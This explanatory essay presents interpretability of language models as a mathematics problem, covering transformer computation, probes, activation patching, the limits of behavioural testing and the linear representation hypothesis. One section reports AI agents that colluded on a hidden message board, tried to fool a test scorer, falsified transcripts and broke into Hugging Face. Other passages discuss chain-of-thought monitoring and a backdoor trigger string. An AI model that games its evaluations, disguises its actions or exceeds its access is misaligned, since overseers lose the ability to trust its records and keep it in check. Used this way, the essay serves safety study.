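# Interpretability of large language models as a mathematical problem

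## What is known and what is unexplained in a language model

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such functions. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and evaluates the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

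The engineers behind a language model wrote its formula and chose its training data, but they did not choose its adjustable numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of these numbers, but nobody yet knows how to use them to explain in full why the model gives one answer and not another. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model produces its outputs, in terms that people can understand and check. Some mathematicians now regard it as a problem for their own subject, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts the open problems in interpretability by field, from algebra to geometry, so that specialists can find the ones near their own work. The argument for involving mathematicians is that safe use of these systems needs an understanding that tests of behaviour cannot supply, and that this understanding has to be largely mathematical.

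### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, the GPT-4 tokenizer splits "discontinuity" into "dis", "contin" and "uity" (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, 2023). The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

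Each token becomes a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. One table supplies a vector for every token in the vocabulary (the embedding), and a second vector marks the position in the text:

$$x_i = E(w_i) + p(i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. The vector $x_i$ is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each position. Attention and feed-forward steps then alternate, each adding a vector to the stream.

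An attention step carries information from one position to another. It multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value,

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i,$$

and compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The comparison yields positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

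where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. This recipe, exponentiate and divide by the total, is the softmax. The step then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the residual stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The restriction to $j \le i$ is needed because the model has to predict the later text. A real layer runs many such "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their results.

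A feed-forward step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_1$, adds a vector $b_1$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The textbook choice is ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max(0,t)$. The coordinates of the result are called "neurons". A second matrix $W_2$ maps them back to $d$ dimensions, and the step adds the output and a vector $b_2$ to $x_i$: $$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

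Since every step only adds, the vector after $L$ layers is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

with $h_0$ for the embeddings and MLP for the feed-forward step. The sum lets a researcher ask how much any one component contributed. (Real models also rescale the vectors between steps, an operation called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues leave out of the formula for simplicity.) At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the last position into one score per token of the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

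### One pass by hand

In this example, a model with two dimensions, one layer and weights set by hand is given the three tokens "keys near table". The next word should be "are", since "keys" is the subject. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "keys", (−1, 0) for "key", (0, 0) for "near", (0, 1) for "tables" and (0, −1) for "table". The position vector is (−1, 0) at the third position and zero elsewhere. Adding each token's embedding to its position vector gives the starting vectors (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, −1).

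Only the last position decides the next token, so we compute only that one. Let $W_Q = (-1, 0)$, $W_K = (0.69, 0)$ and $W_V = (7, 0)$, so every query, key and value is a single number. The query at the third position is 1. The keys are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and since the query is 1, these are also the scores. Their exponentials are 2, 1 and 0.5, which total 3.5, so the attention weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The values are 7, 0 and −7, and the weighted mixture is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The matrix $W_O$ puts the 3 in the first coordinate, and the running vector becomes (−1, −1) + (3, 0) = (2, −1).

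The feed-forward step has a single neuron, with $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_1 = -1$. It computes max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 and adds that to the first coordinate, giving (3, −1). The unembedding sets the score of "are" to the first coordinate, the score of "is" to minus the first coordinate, and the score of "and" to zero. (A real model scores its whole vocabulary.) The scores 3, −3 and 0 have exponentials of about 20.1, 0.05 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 95.0% for "are", 0.2% for "is" and 4.7% for "and".

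The same arithmetic on other inputs gives:

| Input | Final vector | "are" | "is" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys near table | (3, −1) | 95.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| keys near tables | (3, 1) | 95.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| key near table | (−4.5, −1) | 0.01% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| key near tables | (−4.5, 1) | 0.01% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Each step of a commercial model's computation is no harder than this. The computation is just much larger, with vectors of thousands of coordinates, dozens of layers, and billions or even trillions of weights.

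### Where the weights come from

Nobody sets the weights of a real model by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text. The measure of badness, the loss, is the average surprise at the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(w_{i+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_i\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. If "keys near table" continues with "are", the toy model's surprise is −log 0.950, or about 0.05. If it continues with "and", the surprise is about 3.05.

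Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss changes with each weight and $\eta$ is the step size. For a softmax, the derivative of the surprise with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus one. The weight that connects the first coordinate to "are" therefore has gradient (0.950 − 1) × 3 ≈ −0.15, and with a step size of 0.1 it rises from 1 to about 1.015. Training repeatedly updates every weight at once in this way. Frieder and colleagues report that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

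Let $r$ be the true distribution of human text and $s$ be the model's distribution. The loss, which is the expected surprise, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(r\|s)$, a standard measure of how badly $s$ approximates $r$, plus the entropy of human text, which does not depend on the model's weights. As Levine puts it, training a language model means reducing a KL divergence. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers.

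Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The model recomputes the activations, the intermediate vectors such as (2, −1) and (3, −1) above, for every input.

### What the numbers leave unexplained

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at any moment of training, which few other sciences can match. They attribute the difficulty of understanding these systems to their complexity, not to a lack of access. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the situation to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode in every neuron, yet being unable to predict the response to a new prompt.

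One open question is which properties of the text the activations represent. In the toy model, the first coordinate was set up to hold the number of the subject. But if we rotate the whole two-dimensional space by 45 degrees and adjust the matrices to match, "keys" becomes (0.71, 0.71), "table" becomes (0.71, −0.71), and the final vector for "keys near table" becomes (2.83, 1.41). Every output probability is the same as before, but neither coordinate means anything by itself. Nothing in training favors the original coordinates over the rotated ones. Real models may complicate this further by storing more properties than they have dimensions.

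Even with a list of properties, we would not know which algorithm the model carries out with them. The toy model's algorithm is "copy the number of the first noun to the last position, then match the verb to it". Researchers have recovered descriptions like this for a few simple tasks, such as retrieving a word from earlier in a sentence or doing small sums. The results are often untidy. Quanta Magazine describes models that follow different procedures for trivial variations of one task, and models with several separate groups of components that do the same job.

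The practical gap is in knowing how a model will behave on new inputs. Suppose we change the toy model's unembedding so that the score of "are" is three times the second coordinate, and the score of "is" is the negative of that. The altered model gives the same probabilities as the original on "keys near tables", and both strongly favour "is" on "key near table". We could hardly distinguish them using a training set in which the two nouns always agree. But on "keys near table", the altered model gives 95% to "is", because it follows the nearest noun. Anyone can see this in the weights of a two-dimensional model, but nobody can see it just by looking at billions of weights.

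### Three separate questions

People who discuss "understanding" a model often confuse what a particular trained model computes, how training produced that computation, and what a transformer could compute if its weights were chosen freely.

Interpretability studies what a particular trained model computes, though usage of the term is not quite settled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) limits interpretability to the question "how?" and assigns "why did it produce this output?" to a neighbouring field, explainability. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for both questions, but call work "mechanistic" only if it looks inside the model and also tests its claims by changing something there. The testing requirement excludes a fair amount of work that only describes activations.

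Explaining how training produced a model means explaining a process in time, which is determined by the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of this process, which they call learning mechanics, and they compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. The comparison is useful because it allows the two fields to work at different levels of detail. Learning mechanics would predict aggregate quantities such as the final loss, and it could succeed without describing the procedure one particular model uses to choose verbs.

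Complexity theorists have proved theorems about what transformers can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. Consider a transformer that has a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows logarithmically with input length, and no intermediate steps before it answers yes or no. It can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Writing out intermediate tokens before answering (a "chain of thought") extends what a transformer can compute. With polynomially many intermediate tokens, one idealised variant solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

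These theorems are strong because they hold for any choice of weights. For the same reason, they cannot be used to distinguish the toy model that tracks the subject from the one that tracks the nearest noun, since both are transformers of the same shape.

### Reading a property and changing it

The most common way to look for a property inside a model is with a probe, a simple function, usually linear, that predicts the property from the activations. To build one, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activation vector $h$ for each, labels each sentence by hand ("subject plural" or "subject singular"), and fits a direction $w$ and threshold $c$ so that $w \cdot h > c$ picks out the plural cases. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information about the property.

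A probe can succeed for reasons that reveal little about the model, and a flexible enough probe can learn nearly anything. As a control, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that baseline and keeping probes simple. Neither precaution shows whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

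In the toy model, suppose a probe's training sentences are "keys near tables" and "key near table", with final vectors (3, 1) and (−4.5, −1). A probe that looks only at the second coordinate predicts the number of the subject with 100% accuracy, but it is detecting the number of the other noun, which matches the subject's in both sentences. The probe is right about the other noun on all four inputs in the table, but this doesn't explain how the model picks a verb, because later steps only ever multiply the second coordinate by zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same grammatical case, a noun in a prepositional phrase, as its standard example of a property that varies with the text and should not affect the prediction.

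A researcher can settle the question here with an intervention, which means changing an activation in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. On "keys near tables", changing the second coordinate from 1 to −1 leaves the probability of "are" at 95.0%. Changing the first coordinate from 3 to −4.5, its value for "key near table", switches the model's output to "is", with probability 98.9%.

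That last edit is a small case of activation patching, which goes as follows. Run the model on one input and record an activation. Run it on a second input that differs in the property of interest, and at the chosen layer and position overwrite the activation, or just its component along the probe's direction, with the recorded value. If the output moves towards what the first input would have given, the patched component carries information that the model uses. A related test, amnesic probing, removes the component along the probe's direction instead,

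$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and measures what the model can no longer do.

In trained networks too, a probe can read a property that the network does not use. In controlled tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted a property with high accuracy from networks trained on synthetic data, even though the task did not require that property. The evidence is mixed, however. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment that used a probe for subject–verb agreement to guide changes to a model's activations. The model then did better on hard agreement examples, so the probe had found something the model used. Another experiment in the review removed probed features and led to the conclusion that probes do not always find what the model uses.

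*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, in which probes are at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Intervening along a single probed direction had an effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no effect distinguishable from chance in BAGEL.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights, from Pythia, an open model family with saved snapshots from training. At step 1,000, the earliest snapshot in the study, a linear probe could read the target variable in every model, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing at that point, at 0.524, and reached 0.909 by the end of training. However, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, pushing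 the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer, compared with pushes of equal size in random directions. The push made answers worse in four of the other five combinations and improved them in one, which came partway through training, so it helped none of the fully trained models.

Xun deliberately used the simplest intervention available, adding one vector at one place. Its failure does not show that the models ignore the variable, because they may use it in a form that a different edit would reach. Trained networks also have redundant parts. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts took over its function. Positive results are limited too, because patching tests one layer, one position and one component at a time. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which there was strong evidence that a model stored a fact in one place, but researchers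 could change the fact by editing somewhere else.

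## Why testing a model's behaviour may not be enough for safe use

Developers check whether a language model is safe mainly by testing it. They try many inputs, including some that ought to provoke harmful answers, and look at the outputs. They can do all of this without knowing how the model works. The argument that somebody should also know how it works has five premises:

1. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model could receive.
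2. Models that work in different ways can give the same outputs on every tested input.
3. Whether a model is safe depends on its outputs for the untested inputs too.
4. Knowledge of the mechanism could tell a safe model from an unsafe one that passes the same tests.
5. To do this, the knowledge has to be exact enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

If the premises are true, a precise account of the mechanism could reveal dangers that tests miss. The conclusion that safe use *needs* such an account requires a further premise, that nothing else could reveal those dangers, and the main objections are to that premise.

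In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that nobody can reliably predict a model's harmful behaviour or rule it out, because nobody understands the model's internal mechanisms. Filters block some "jailbreaks" (tricks that get forbidden answers out of a model), but people learn of a new one only when somebody finds that it works. Levine calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally, and adds that systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ in legibility.

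The fifth premise concerns mathematics. The Fields medallist Tsimerman (2026) writes in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely, reproducibly and rigorously. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman wants to bring the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to the study of AI.

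### How much a clean test record proves

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different prompts of ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but most real prompts are much longer than ten tokens.

Testers therefore have to sample. Suppose they draw $n$ prompts independently, in the same proportions in which users will send them, and the model fails on a fraction $p$ of such prompts. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

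$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean up to about 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day with the same confidence, they would need three billion tests without a failure. The harm from 10,000 failures a day could range from a nuisance, if they are wrong dates, to a catastrophe, if they are working instructions for a weapon.

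The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts in use. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in a million test prompts but one in a thousand real ones. The testers then have a 74% chance of never seeing such a request in 300,000 test prompts, even though the model would fail a million times a day in use. In general, if no prompt is more than $K$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $K$ times the rate in testing. Here $K$ is 1,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

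Nobody knows $K$ in advance, because people find new uses for a model after its release. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for prompts on which the model fails. The average failure rate hardly matters to them, because they can reuse one working jailbreak many times.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Even on the inputs that testers cover, the usual scoring can hide failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are arranged in families of four closely related ones.

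On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is expected from arithmetic alone. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. People overlook this when they read "97%" and give a model a routine job.

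The exam overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because its makers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd for such a capable system. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to text. The exam is itself a behavioural test, so its results are as much a reason to improve such tests as a reason not to rely on them.

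For safety, it matters whether a model that answers a question correctly will also be right on slightly different versions of it, and on the same question asked another day. Testers want to infer this from a correct answer. For the best models of late 2026, that inference mostly holds for easy questions, but it sometimes fails, and testers have no obvious pattern to help them predict when.

### Models that pass for different reasons

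In the toy example of subject–verb agreement, one model followed the subject and another followed the nearest noun, and tests could hardly distinguish them when both nouns were singular or both were plural. Levine gives a more realistic example, a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities. The tool does well on problems withheld from training because they reuse the same standard forms and substitutions as the training problems. When mathematicians start using it, it fails on boundary cases such as equality and zero denominators. A tool with a general method and a tool with stored templates would have had the same test score. Similarly, an agent can learn to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

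A more imaginative tester could have found the problem in these examples, but it is easy to construct a case where imagination doesn't help. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one particular string of ten tokens, in which case it does whatever the user asks. A random ten-token prompt matches that string with probability $10^{-47}$, so no feasible amount of random testing would distinguish this model from one without the secret string.

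Testing is also especially unreliable for detecting deceit. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be somewhat informative, but nobody would rely on it. In 2025 Amodei conceded that there was no solid evidence of deceptive or power-seeking AI in real-world situations, and that this was one reason the debate had become so polarised. Much more evidence was available a year later.

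### The Hugging Face break-in and the reasoning that explained it

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after starting out on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on a message board that agents had set up, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

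Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they tried to fool the automatic scorer instead. They wrongly expected the scorer to read the transcripts of their work, so they researched ways to falsify those transcripts. Over 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contain commands disguised as other commands. These disguises were small experiments and easy to spot, but they undermine an assumption behind the arithmetic above, that the record of a test is accurate whatever the tested system does.

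METR's main evidence was about 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's written chain of thought. A list of commands would have been enough to show that the agents broke in, but the reasoning helped the investigators infer why. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing the answers. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time.

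The investigators learned a lot about what went wrong, and about the agents' apparent motives, without explaining any weights. This counts against the claim that safe use requires knowledge of the mechanism. If models always wrote out their reasoning truthfully and in plain language, much of the case for interpretability would no longer be urgent.

The investigation was already difficult, however. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

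For monitoring of this kind to work at all, according to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, five conditions have to hold:

- The model has to write out its reasoning, and need to do so for complex tasks.
- People have to be able to read the text.
- The text has to match the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
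- The text has to help the monitor do better than it would by watching actions alone.

The first condition is already weakening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model through its chain of thought, and said the model could complete far more tasks without one. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Developers can also undermine the third condition by accident. If they penalise a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out whatever was penalised and behave as before.

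Reasoning that people can't read may become more common for commercial reasons. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in vectors and never convert it to words, which takes far fewer steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that an overseer of such a model must rely on probing its activations or decoding them into text, and that it is unclear how much of the lost oversight these methods recover. The experiments on unused properties showed that probes can find information the model never acts on. If readable reasoning goes away, overseers will therefore have to answer questions about activations that they could skip when they could read the reasoning.

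### Technology that worked before anyone understood it

Many machines were useful before anyone could explain how they worked. Simon and colleagues mention that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and that people developed aircraft by trial and error before they had a mature theory of aerodynamics. Similarly, doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. These cases suggest that safe use does not always require a theory of the mechanism.

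I think the more telling question is why testing worked as well as it did in those cases.

A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so one test at the heaviest load covers infinitely many lighter loads that were never tested. An engineer can conclude this without a theory of steel, knowing only that heavier loads are harder to bear.

Nobody has found a comparable ordering for prompts. Kelly and colleagues note that models which perform at gold-medal level in programming contests can still fail on elementary tasks, so success on hard prompts does not imply success on easy ones. The precedents therefore refute the demand for a complete theory before any use, but not the weaker demand for some justified link between tested and untested inputs.

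When an early steam boiler exploded, it injured the people nearby, and engineers elsewhere could learn from the accident. But copies of a language model all have the same weights, so a flaw in one is present in all of them at the same time.

Another way to manage without understanding is to limit what a model may do. Amodei observes that companies already keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings, because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. This gives up the benefits of AI in those settings, and it works only as long as everyone refrains from using AI there. Simon and colleagues do not treat the steam engine as a reason to do without theory. They expect some regulation of AI to be necessary, and argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate.

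### Learning what an agent knows from what it chooses

Richens and Everitt (2024) gave a more precise reason to take behaviour seriously in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that anyone who watches a sufficiently adaptable agent make choices can reconstruct a causal model of the agent's environment.

In their setting, the environment consists of variables that influence one another. Each variable $V_i$ takes its value with a probability that depends on its direct causes, its "parents" $\mathrm{pa}_i$. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility $U$. An experimenter can carry out a local intervention, which replaces the value $v$ of a variable by $f(v)$ for some chosen function $f$. For example, $f$ can be a constant, which fixes the variable, or it can flip a yes to a no. The experimenter can also pick at random between several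 interventions, with known probabilities. The agent learns which intervention or mixture $\sigma$ is in force and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ for that situation:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]$$

An AI system's choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose a system advises on antibiotics in a simulator. Exposure to a bacterium may cause infection, and the system observes neither the exposure nor the infection. Giving the antibiotic is worth 0.6 whether or not the patient is infected. Withholding it is worth 1 if the patient is not infected and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be the probability of infection after exposure.

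The experimenter exposes a fraction $\alpha$ of the patients and keeps the rest free of infection. The overall probability of infection is $\alpha q$, so withholding the antibiotic is worth $1 - \alpha q$. An optimal system withholds it while $\alpha$ is small and starts giving it when $1 - \alpha q$ falls to 0.6. If it switches at $\alpha = 0.5$, then $q = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

To find the probability $r$ of infection without exposure, the experimenter leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of patients unexposed and infects the rest directly. The probability of infection is then $\alpha r + (1 - \alpha)$. If the system switches when $\alpha$ is 2/3, then $\frac{2}{3} r + \frac{1}{3} = 0.4$, and $r = 0.1$. Exposure raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, so it is a cause of infection, and the experimenter has learned this only from decisions about antibiotics. The experimenter can locate each switch to within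 a thousandth in ten queries by halving the interval each time.

A system that is only nearly optimal gives a blurred answer. With a regret of up to 0.02, the first switch could come anywhere from 0.475 to 0.525, which puts $q$ between 0.76 and 0.84. The general theorem has the same form. From policies with regret at most $\delta$ under all mixtures of local interventions, one can reconstruct a model with probabilities $P'$ such that

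$$\left|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\right| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0) = 0$ and $\gamma$ grows linearly for small $\delta$. If the policies are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, to see how the errors depend on the regret.

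The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, which is true of a classifier but not of a robot that moves things around. It excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, and so does not affect the agent's choices.

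Levine describes a later result that removes some of these limits for agents that pursue goals with many steps. The observer can recover how the environment responds to actions, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals that chain $n$ sub-goals. Recovering an agent's goal and world-model together is harder, and impossible in general without further assumptions. In the antibiotic example, the switch at $\alpha = 0.5$ fits $q = 0.8$ if the antibiotic is worth 0.6, but the switch alone would fit $q = 0.4$ equally well if the antibiotic were worth 0.8.

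The theorem requires low regret under *every* local intervention, which is the demanding condition for the safety argument. An agent that meets it already copes with a huge range of changed circumstances, which is roughly what a safety tester hopes to establish. The theorem does not cover the agents that should worry the tester, which do well in tests and badly elsewhere. Like the rule about beams, it draws broad conclusions from a few tests by assuming a regularity that holds everywhere.

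The theorem also does not show how the agent works internally. An observer could calculate either the policy or the causal model from the other, but this does not imply that the agent stores the probability 0.8 anywhere or that some part of it represents infection.

### What an account of the mechanism would have to deliver

When Amodei wrote, there was still little evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what tests miss. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the tools were necessary. Amodei's long-term aim is a kind of brain scan for AI that would reliably detect a wide range of problems, including deceit and susceptibility to jailbreaks.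 In 2025 he expected it within five to ten years.

Such a scan could expose the model with the secret string without finding the string. Suppose the model stores only the result of applying a one-way function to the string. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who understood the weights still couldn't tell which prompt unlocks the model, but they would see that it applies the function to its input, compares the result with a stored value, and behaves differently if the two match. They could then reject the model or remove the second behaviour. So the fifth premise is too strong if it requires predicting every output, because it is enough to predict that a dangerous output exists.

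A loose account, however, can fail in the same way as a test. The earlier description of the toy model, that it copies the number of the first noun, fits all four phrases we tried. In the odd phrase "key keys table", the first noun is singular, so the description predicts "is". But the three attention weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, the first coordinate ends up at about 1.67, and the model gives "are" a probability of 82%.

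We can see from the numbers that this happens because the position vector is zero at both of the first two places. The model therefore cannot distinguish the order of the first two words, and its attention gives more weight to plurals. The second word was always "near" in the four original phrases, so they did not reveal the problem.

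## When a concept is a direction in a model's activations

Explaining a model's mechanism requires stating what its activations represent. The most common answer is the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, a plural subject would shift an activation one way along a direction, and a singular subject would shift it the opposite way.

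The idea dates back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The early evidence was mixed, though. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the name in 2025, up from 2 in 2022.

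### Reading, steering and varying along a line

Suppose a model has processed the words "The keys on the table", and let $h$ be the activation vector at the last token. Levine uses this phrase to distinguish reading a concept from changing it. The word vectors of 2013 suggest a further claim, so "grammatical number is a direction" can mean any of these:

- A linear function can read the concept. This is what a linear probe tests, with a rule such as $w \cdot h > c$ for plural subjects.
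- Adding a vector can change the concept. Replacing $h$ with $h + v$ raises the log-probability of "are" relative to "is". Such a $v$ is a steering vector.
- The concept varies along a line. Whenever two texts differ only in the number of the subject, their activations differ by a positive multiple of one fixed vector.

One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. Xun's probes read a variable almost perfectly in models where pushing the activations along the same direction usually had no detectable effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one may not support the others.

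People also disagree about how many concepts the hypothesis covers. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false, and the days of the week, discussed below, are a counterexample. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute, because finding that one concept is not a direction is no evidence about other concepts.

Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. A piece's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but only through an "exclusive or", which a linear function of two separate yes/no signals cannot compute.

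### Why a reader is not a steering vector

Both $w$ and $v$ are lists of $d$ numbers, so we can easily train a probe and then add its weights to the activation. But the two lists transform differently when we change coordinates. If $h' = Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, then a steering vector becomes $v' = Av$, while a reader must become $w' = A^{-\top}w$ to return the same number as before. Mathematicians call a reader a covector because it transforms this way.

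For example, the reader (1, 0) returns the first coordinate of an activation $(x, y)$. Changing coordinates to $(x,\, y + kx)$ leaves the reader as (1, 0), since the first coordinate is the same, but changes the steering vector (1, −1) to $(1,\, k - 1)$. Since $k$ could be any number, the reader alone does not determine the second coordinate of the steering vector.

Yao and colleagues prove in general that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns readers into vectors consistently in every coordinate system is the useless one that turns every reader into zero. An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, supplies the missing information. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to an activation has chosen the ordinary dot product, perhaps without noticing.

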